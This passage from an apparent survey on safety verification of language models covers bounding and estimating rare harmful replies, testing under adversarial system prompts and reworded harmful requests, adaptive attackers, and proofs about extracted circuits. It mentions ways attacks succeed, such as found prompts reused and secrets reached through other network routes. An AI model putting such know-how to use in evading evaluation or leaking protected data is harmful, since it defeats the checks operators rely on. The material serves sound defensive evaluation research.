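Such variants can account for most of the probability. Cooper and colleagues measured how likely models are to reproduce 50-token passages from *The Great Gatsby* with up to five token edits. Their search keeps the 20 most likely partial texts at each step, then adds up the exact probabilities of all the close copies it found. This gives a sound lower bound and takes about as much compute as 20 random samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 samples. For one passage, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text with probability 14.3% and some close copy with probability at least 71.6%.

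For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages had a probability below 0.001 when only exact copies counted, but above 0.001 when close copies also counted. For 80% of these passages, the model could never produce the exact text, because sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens. The close copies typically differed by as little as the spacing around a dash. The one-line text search for the alarm code could miss most disclosures in the same way. The method can also calculate an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues found it was often too loose to use.

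### Long replies and small tolerances

BEAVER treats a reply that reaches the length limit as finished. If the limit is 32 tokens and the model would give the alarm code at token 40, the reply counts as compliant. In a reply to a self-harm request, the first 32 tokens may contain little more than an expression of sympathy, so the certificate would not cover any advice that followed.

Raising the limit makes the tree grow quickly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's branching factor, the effective number of choices it has for each token. Training a model to be a helpful and safe assistant can reduce this number from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. If it stayed at 1.2, there would be about 19 plausible replies of 16 tokens, 340 of 32 tokens and 80 million of 100 tokens. They found that the branching factor usually falls further as the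 reply continues, but even at 1.05 there would be more than two million plausible replies of 300 tokens. Unlikely replies add little to these counts, but a proof has to include them.

Proving that a model refuses is particularly hard because the model can word the same refusal in thousands of ways. If each wording has a probability below the tolerance, BEAVER leaves them all unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this in a separate test of reasoning models, where most of the answers that followed a decision to refuse remained unresolved.

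A smaller tolerance helps, but slowly. With Qwen3-4B and the 300 secure-code prompts, they obtained the following results.

| Tolerance | Average forward passes | Average gap between the bounds | Risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39.3% | 100 / 24 / 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 24.7% | 104 / 53 / 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15.3% | 108 / 93 / 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took about 5.3 times as many forward passes and narrowed the gap by less than 40%. If this trend continued, reducing the gap to 1% would take roughly 80 million forward passes per prompt. Proving that the alarm code appears less than once in a million replies would require a gap 10,000 times smaller than that. With the settings of the main experiments, the discarded branches alone would rule out such a proof. Even in the email task, where they mattered least, they held 0.15% of the probability on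 average, which is 1,500 times the one-in-a-million limit.

The size of the gap can depend heavily on the sampling settings. The main results are for temperature 1 without truncation. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, sampling only from the 20 most likely tokens and the top 80% of the probability, the average gap on secure code fell from 24.8% to 1.1%. Only nine prompts remained unresolved, and the search needed about a quarter as many forward passes. If truncation leaves few enough possible replies, BEAVER can set the tolerance to zero and calculate the exact probability. An operator with fixed sampling settings and short replies could therefore obtain a strong certificate for those settings.

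### Searching for rare violations

Nazeri and colleagues published a related method in July 2026 for violations that are too rare to appear in a modest number of samples. Their method also explores a tree of replies and adds up exact probabilities, but it uses the model's hidden states to choose which branches to explore.

The method starts with 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies. It averages the model's hidden states for each group, and the difference between the averages gives a direction *v* associated with harmful text. Each unfinished text *y* then gets the score

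(*b* / length of *y* + Σ cos(*v*, hidden state of *y*)) × P(*y* | prompt),

where the sum runs over the model's layers and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The first term, with a constant *b*, gives short texts a chance even if they don't yet look harmful. The search expands the text with the highest score. When the oracle flags a text, the search adds the text's probability to the lower bound and doesn't explore its continuations, so it counts no reply twice. Half the budget goes to this search, and the other half to extending promising texts with their likeliest next tokens.

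The bound is sound even though the direction *v* isn't guaranteed to be a good one, because the sum includes only the probabilities of texts that the oracle flagged. A poor direction leads the search to harmless branches, which makes the bound smaller.

Nazeri and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on several harmful requests, with replies of up to 128 tokens and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, random sampling found no violations, while the search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of one. The lower bound for Phi-4 on another request was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The sampling result isn't surprising, because 1,000 tokens allow very few replies. The reported confidence limits for these two experiments imply between about 11 and 95 replies per setting.

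In some other runs, sampling gave a higher lower bound than the search. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the oracle flagged 10% of sampled replies, which puts the true rate above 2.7% with 95% confidence. The search proved a lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than 10 trillion times too small. The flagged replies probably varied so much that the search covered only a tiny part of them. A very small lower bound from the search is therefore not evidence that violations are rare.

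The oracle in most of these experiments was a short list of words. It flags any reply that contains a listed word, including a refusal that mentions the word in its explanation. Several of the replies the search found begin with warnings or a partial refusal, although some go on to give real information. A word list for self-harm replies would also flag refusals that mention a listed word.

A lower bound on the probability of a violation can prove that a model breaks a specification, but only if the bound exceeds the permitted limit. The bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, for example, would not prove a breach of a limit of one in a million. It would not prove that the model meets the limit either, because no lower bound can.

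Wadhwa and colleagues implemented the method of Nazeri and colleagues themselves and ran it on 50 prompts per task for two models, giving it the same number of forward passes on each prompt as BEAVER had used. On toxicity, it proved 6 prompts risky for one model and 20 for the other, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. On secure code, it proved 12 and 13, compared with 19 and 18. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky only if violations have a probability above 10%, and the other method is meant for much rarer violations.

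### Estimates below the reach of the bounds

For violation rates around one in 10,000, statistical estimates are currently much more informative than proved upper bounds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 replies from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

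A classifier judged these replies, so with this many attempts, false flags could account for some of the results. The much lower share for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false flags were very rare, at least on that model's replies.

Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples with a technique called importance sampling. They altered each model so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from the altered version *q*, and corrected for the change. For *k* sampled replies *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the estimated probability of harm under the original model *p* is

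(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ) × *p*(*y*ᵢ) / *q*(*y*ᵢ),

where *h* is 1 if the classifier flags the reply and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts for one hundredth. With this correction, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far too low if the original model has harmful replies that the altered one rarely writes.

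## Extending a result from one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt may be a poor guide to another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.0015 for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A claim about many prompts therefore has to specify which prompts are in the population and how often each occurs. It usually also needs a statistical argument, because nobody can check every prompt in a large population.

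### What a clean test shows

Suppose the operator draws *n* prompts independently from the population, samples one reply to each, and finds no violations. Let *p* be the probability that a random prompt and a random reply to it produce a violation. The chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

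After n trials with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, so the model could still commit 300 violations in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The 95% means that the procedure gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

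Tests that find no failures can't show which of two models is better, either. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to avoid a particular security flaw in the code it writes. A sample of 2,000 replies from either the original or the retrained model typically contained no failures. That put both failure rates below about 0.15% but didn't show whether the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand replies to establish that it had.

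The rate *p* is also an average over prompts. A rate of 0.0003 could mean that every prompt reveals the alarm code 0.03% of the time, or that three prompts in 10,000 always reveal it. The second case is much worse, because anyone who finds one of those prompts can use it again. An average can also hide a high violation rate among a small group of users. If 1% of users write in a certain language, 10,000 random trials include about 100 of their prompts, and 100 trials without a violation only show that the rate for that language is below 3%.

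### Clopper-Pearson intervals

If the test finds *x* violations, the operator can calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, which has a lower and an upper end. At 95% confidence, the lower end is the rate at which *x* or more violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which *x* or fewer would:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The sum runs over *k* from *x* to *n* for the lower end and from 0 to *x* for the upper end. Four violations in 10,000 trials give an interval from about 109 to 1,024 in a million.

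The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the rate and the number of trials. With no violations, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/*n*. This is slightly higher than 3/*n* because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Nazeri and colleagues observed that the bounds jump whenever a new violation is found. The tester should therefore fix *n* in advance, because stopping when the bounds look favourable would invalidate the stated confidence.

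### From BEAVER's verdicts to a population

BEAVER's proofs cover the possible replies to a single prompt, but results from a sample of prompts can also support a claim about the population they came from. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues verified a random sample of 300 prompts from a population of 4,096 to 10,000. A program had assembled the adversarial system prompts in these populations at random from prepared texts. A Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated from the number of sampled prompts that BEAVER proved risky (those with a violation probability above 10%), estimates the share of the population that it would prove risky.

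| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy contexts are risky for each of the five models. For secure code, the figure is at least 27%. The privacy intervals all overlap, so the test doesn't show that any model leaks less than the others. The toxicity results clearly separate the two Qwen3 models from the rest. The chance that at least one of five 95% intervals is wrong may exceed 5%. With 99% intervals, all five hold at once with at least 95% confidence, and the privacy figure falls only slightly, to 40.8%.

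The upper ends can understate the share of risky prompts, because prompts that BEAVER couldn't decide count as not risky. Qwen3-4B's toxicity interval ends at 22.8%, but BEAVER proved only 142 of the 300 prompts safe. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that count implies that at least about 42% of the population is safe, so up to about 58% could be risky.

When the certified bounds for individual prompts are low, the bound on the overall rate depends mainly on how many prompts were sampled. Suppose BEAVER proved that, for each of 300 sampled prompts, the model reveals 482913 with probability at most one in a million. Up to 1% of the population could still be prompts that always make the model reveal it, so the bound on the overall rate would be about 1%, or 10,000 times the bound for each sampled prompt. Getting the overall bound close to one in a million would take about three million prompts,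 as many as a test that samples one reply per prompt.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, which adds another random step. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled these chains and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a violation in the answer that followed each one. They tested two models with ten prompts per task and 50 chains per prompt. They counted a secure-code chain as safe if its last code draft passed the oracle's security rules, and a toxicity chain as safe if the model decided in it to refuse.

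| Model and task | Safe chains | Answer proved risky |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |

In the secure-code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the drafted code passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. These results are therefore better evidence that reading the chain can miss a risk than that the models often abandon a safe plan.

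A decision to refuse was more informative. When the chain didn't decide to refuse, BEAVER proved the answer risky 58% of the time for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 51% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. However, it could prove the answer safe after only 45 of the first model's 103 refusing chains and one of the second model's 301. A chain that ends with a decision to refuse a self-harm request is good evidence about the answer, but the answer still needs its own check.

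Ten prompts are also a very small sample. Chains for the same prompt have a lot in common, so a Clopper-Pearson interval that treated all 500 chains per task as independent would probably be much too narrow. The choice of chain matters as well, since nine of the ten secure-code prompts for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were risky after some chains and safe after others.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

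Several methods can estimate failure rates so low that a test of practical size would probably find no failures. These estimates lack the guarantee that a proof or a Clopper-Pearson interval provides.

Using importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model it samples from must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't write a reasoning chain.

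ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, compares a model before and after safety training, then reverses the effect of the training and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. For each possible next token, the altered model's log-probability is

log *p*(before) + α × (log *p*(before) − log *p*(after)),

plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the model before training, and higher values usually produce more failures. From up to about 1,000 labelled replies at one high value of α, ALE measures the failure rate and how steeply its logarithm changes. It then follows a straight line back to α = −1. It also calculates an importance sampling estimate from the same replies.

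Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. But nothing guarantees that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. The effect of a small error in the slope also grows with the distance extrapolated. In the paper's main example, the line runs from α = 4.5 to −1, so misjudging the growth factor per unit of α by 20% would change the estimate by a factor of 2.7.

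In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare prompts instead of rare replies. They used transformers with one to four layers that always choose the most likely token. They drew each prompt token independently and estimated how often the model would output a particular token. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Measuring them took 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of prompt, while each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

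For the four-layer model, the best method searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, then corrected its estimate for the bias this introduced. Its typical error was a factor of about five, compared with 14 for always guessing the same value. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs to fit known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. They also note that importance sampling over prompts often returns zero for the rarest targets, because the search finds no prompt that produces them.

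A search would fail in the same way if only an obscure password made a model reveal the alarm code. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no example of a failure. It records the model's internal numbers just before the final scores, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines parts from different prompts. About 65,000 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than the search methods, partly because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

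Parulekar and Liu instead split a rare event into stages. An event with probability one in a million can be the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. On the one-layer and four-layer models, this method was more accurate than recombining records when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Recombining tends to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

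A developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt is to cause a violation after launch, when the model receives far more prompts than any test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a violation for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. The method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, and the power law predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

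Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller test that sampled full replies and searched them for keywords, the forecasts were also fairly accurate.

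Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their own estimates. If a share *F* of prompts has a violation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* random prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. With *F* = 99.9% and 1,000 prompts, that chance is 63%. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the random split probably put versions of the same request in both groups, which would have made prediction easier.

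### Attackers who search for prompts

Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. An attacker who reads each reply, changes the prompt and keeps whatever works produces prompts that are neither independent nor typical of the test distribution.

A bound on the violation rate can be extended to a different distribution of prompts if the change is limited. If an attacker is at most *K* times as likely as the tester to send any given prompt, the attacker's violation rate is at most *K* times the original rate. With *K* = 10, a bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.003. But an attacker who has found a working prompt can send it every time. If the tester draws from 10,000 equally likely prompts, *K* is then 10,000 and the bound becomes 3, which is useless because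 a probability is never more than 1. If the attacker's prompt is outside the tester's population, no value of *K* is large enough, because the tester has no chance of sending it.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. But each input's probability is then tiny. If all 16-token prompts from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens were equally likely, a single bad prompt would add only about 2 × 10⁻⁸² to the violation rate, far less than these methods can estimate.

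Certificates that show a model is risky hold against attackers, because an attacker can always draw prompts from the same population. For Gemma-3-12B, at least 42.6% of the privacy contexts produce a listed email address with probability above 10%. A random context therefore produces a listed address more than 4% of the time, and 100 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of producing at least one. A clever search can only improve on this. The result matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can run them with any system prompt. It applies less to a service that sets its own system prompt and doesn't let users change it.

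A reassuring certificate is more useful when users aren't trying to break the model, which is probably true of most people who ask for help with self-harm. The operator could sample past conversations, taking at most one per user because conversations with the same person aren't independent. If the oracle found no violations in 10,000 of them, the operator could claim a violation rate below 300 in a million for similar conversations. It would have to repeat the test as users and topics changed. Wadhwa and colleagues propose that developers publish a certified risk rate for each oracle and prompt distribution, so that anyone adopting the model can recalculate it for the prompts they expect to receive.

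## Proving properties of circuits extracted from a model

A proof about the mechanism that produces a behaviour could cover prompts very different from those sampled in a test, if the mechanism is small enough to analyze. Researchers therefore look for the part of the network responsible for the behaviour, describe what it does in a readable form, such as a short program, and try to prove that the description matches the network part.

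A circuit is the part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Its edges carry one node's output to another. To find a circuit, researchers delete nodes or edges and keep those necessary for the behaviour. They usually delete a part by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the calculations inside trained networks.

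### A circuit that closes quotation marks

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns claims about circuits into statements that a solver can prove or refute. In the main task, the model reads text with an open quotation mark and chooses the matching closing mark. The specification lists the prompts and allows only two candidate tokens, the single and the double quote. The circuit's decision is the candidate with the higher score. Somani defines four properties.

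| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program. |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same decision. |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, there is a listed prompt where deleting the edge changes the decision. |
| Robustness | The decision stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state moves by up to ε. |

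If the final scores are a linear function of the internal state, robustness needs no search. Let *m* be the correct token's lead over the other candidate, and let *u* and *v* be the lists of weights that produce the two scores. The decision is robust exactly when

ε < *m* / Σᵢ |*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ|.

With a lead of 3 and a sum of 200, for example, the limit is 0.015.

Somani first tested a model with about 8,000 weights on this task and on a similar one with square and curly brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. But when Somani retrained the same architecture, the verifier could not decide robustness for half of the inputs, although it found no violation. A normalization step caused this, and a model without that step passed.

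A model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. Somani replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear alternative and removed all 25 normalization steps, which barely worsened the model's text predictions. The extracted circuits gave disappointing results on 512 new prompts. A quote circuit with 17 edges got 511 right. A bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping 340 edges and all 144 attention heads, so it was hardly simpler than the model.

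To make the model verifiable, Somani therefore replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose positions in the text by simple rules. Retraining the whole model around these programs didn't work, because the retrained model could make the same decisions with the programs removed. Somani then trained only the weights inside the two heads. With both heads switched off, the model computes exactly what it did before this training, so the training can't have created a new way around the programs.

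The final quote circuit has three edges and needs only one of the two programs. Somani proved all four properties for it on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds, with robustness at ε = 0.01.

The proof concerns a modified model and a very narrow question. The model could give both quotation marks a tiny probability and print something else. The solver also found a counterexample outside the listed prompts. As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its decisions with the program's. The proof adds the robustness guarantee, which covers infinitely many internal states.

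Somani also left the circuit unchanged and fitted a small network to its behaviour. A proposed program for the quote task matched every example in the data, but the solver found a three-token input for which the program gave the wrong answer. Even a successful proof of this kind applies only to the small network, which is another reduced model.

### Agreement over a continuous region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that circuits agree with their networks on every input in a continuous region. Let *G* be the network, *C* the circuit, and α the fixed values that replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit. For a region *Z* and a tolerance δ, they require

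‖*C*(*z*; α) − *G*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*.

To prove this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and use a bound propagation tool to compute an upper bound on the difference between their outputs. Proofs of noninterference similarly combine two copies of a program.

A circuit might pass this test only because the chosen α happens to suit it. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, robustness under patching. It requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's output on the original input when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values that some input in the region could produce.

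One study compared circuits found by testing sampled inputs with circuits found by proving the first guarantee at every step. The guarantee holds throughout the region for every circuit found by the second method.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that hold throughout the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
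| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The provable circuits were only slightly larger. For patching, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met the second guarantee. Agreement on samples is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes the network, even near those samples.

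These were small image networks. For text, a small region would again contain few or no other real prompts.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A correct explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation.

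The models use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues used part of this explanation to show that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. Their shorter proofs used more of the explanation.

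| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. But that difference is large for a safety requirement. The models make errors on 0.08% of inputs, while the proof allows for errors on up to 4.69%, almost 60 times as many.

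The bounds are loose because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's weight matrices separately. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the resulting bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice.

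Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of how networks combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two explanations published by earlier researchers gave no useful bound on the networks' accuracy. Using a new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and the proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

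The verifier takes the explanation as input, but the bound it proves holds even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation can only make the bound looser. An AI system could therefore write the explanation for a much larger model without anyone having to trust that the explanation is correct.

Until recently, researchers had to construct these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that approximates a network's internal numbers at many layers as combinations of a few features. If ε₍ₗ₋₁₎ is the error bound after layer *l* − 1, the next bound is

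ε₍ₗ₎ = *K*₍ₗ₎ε₍ₗ₋₁₎ + *e*₍ₗ₎,

where *K*₍ₗ₎ is the most that layer *l* can amplify a difference and *e*₍ₗ₎ is the new error in that layer. The bound can therefore loosen quickly with depth, as in bound propagation.

The researchers tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the effect raised this to 80% but made its approximation about 20% worse.

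### The case against strict proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, concluded that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For example, one neuron in an image network may detect curves and pass the result to a later neuron. A proof that the later neuron responds to curves would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that none does unless they find one.

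Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they try to prove that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives this answer. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. It is defeasible, so the estimate can change when someone finds more structure. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

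ARC measures the quality of an explanation with what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations could have produced either TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

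| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, because "A or not A" is always true. The second explanation only gives a reason to expect TRUE more often than FALSE. Surprise accounting gives credit for partial explanations, whereas a proof that the output is always TRUE either succeeds or fails.

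ARC's more recent work aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, for any network, a method that uses the network's structure can match the accuracy of random sampling with the same computation, and should do much better when that structure is useful. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If analysis of the network suggests they are independent, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the conditions separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

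The same example shows why a heuristic estimate isn't a guarantee. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A sound method would have to allow for this possibility until someone ruled it out.

Memorized secrets are particularly hard to handle. If nobody has found any structure related to the alarm code 482913, the natural default is to assume that the model treats all six-digit codes alike. The estimated probability of that code is then one in a million, whether the model memorized it or never saw it. For a model that memorized the code, the estimate is wrong until the explanation includes whatever training did to store it.

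ARC hopes to find such structure by monitoring training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that an adversary could probably disguise finished weights so well that no efficient analysis would reveal more than the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring training might avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help an operator who receives only the finished weights. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, according to the same account.

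Researchers have made progress on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers, much as bound propagation carries ranges. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also gave useful estimates of some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure. But these networks were untrained, so they had no memorized code or learned refusals, and the algorithm doesn't yet work for trained networks.

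In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Even if ARC succeeds, the result would be a better estimate than sampling can give, but an operator who needed a guarantee would still need a proof.

### Other routes through the network

A proof about a circuit does not cover what the rest of the network can do. Before installing any programs, Somani deleted the two attention heads that the search had selected for closing quotes. The model still made the right decision on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so an engineer who deleted the two heads to remove the behaviour would have changed only 24 decisions. Deleting the whole selected circuit reduced the number of right decisions to 710, close to the 640 that a model would get by always choosing the same mark.

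Suppose an operator finds a refusal circuit and proves that, on 1,000 listed requests for help with self-harm, it scores "I'm sorry" above "Sure" as the start of the reply. Other parts of the network may raise the score of "Sure" enough to reverse that order. Even if the full model begins with "I'm sorry", parts outside the circuit may produce harmful content later in the reply. To show that the model meets the requirement, a proof would have to cover every mechanism that could produce the content, and this one covers only a mechanism that prevents it.

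A secret can also reach the output by several routes. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the result is always *x*₂.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ | 0 |

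Component 1 is the smallest circuit that computes *x*₂. If *x*₂ is the secret, deleting component 1 makes the network always output 0, but components 2 and 4 together still compute *x*₂, and so do 3 and 5. The output is 0 only because the two pairs cancel each other, so any change that disables just one pair makes the network reveal the secret again. Removing every circuit that computes *x*₂ takes at least three deletions, for example components 1, 2 and 3.

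Hadad and colleagues call such a group a blocking set. For the alarm code, the operator would need a blocking set for every circuit that can produce 482913, not just the first one a search finds. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components. In their experiments on small image networks, Hadad and colleagues searched only for groups of up to three components.

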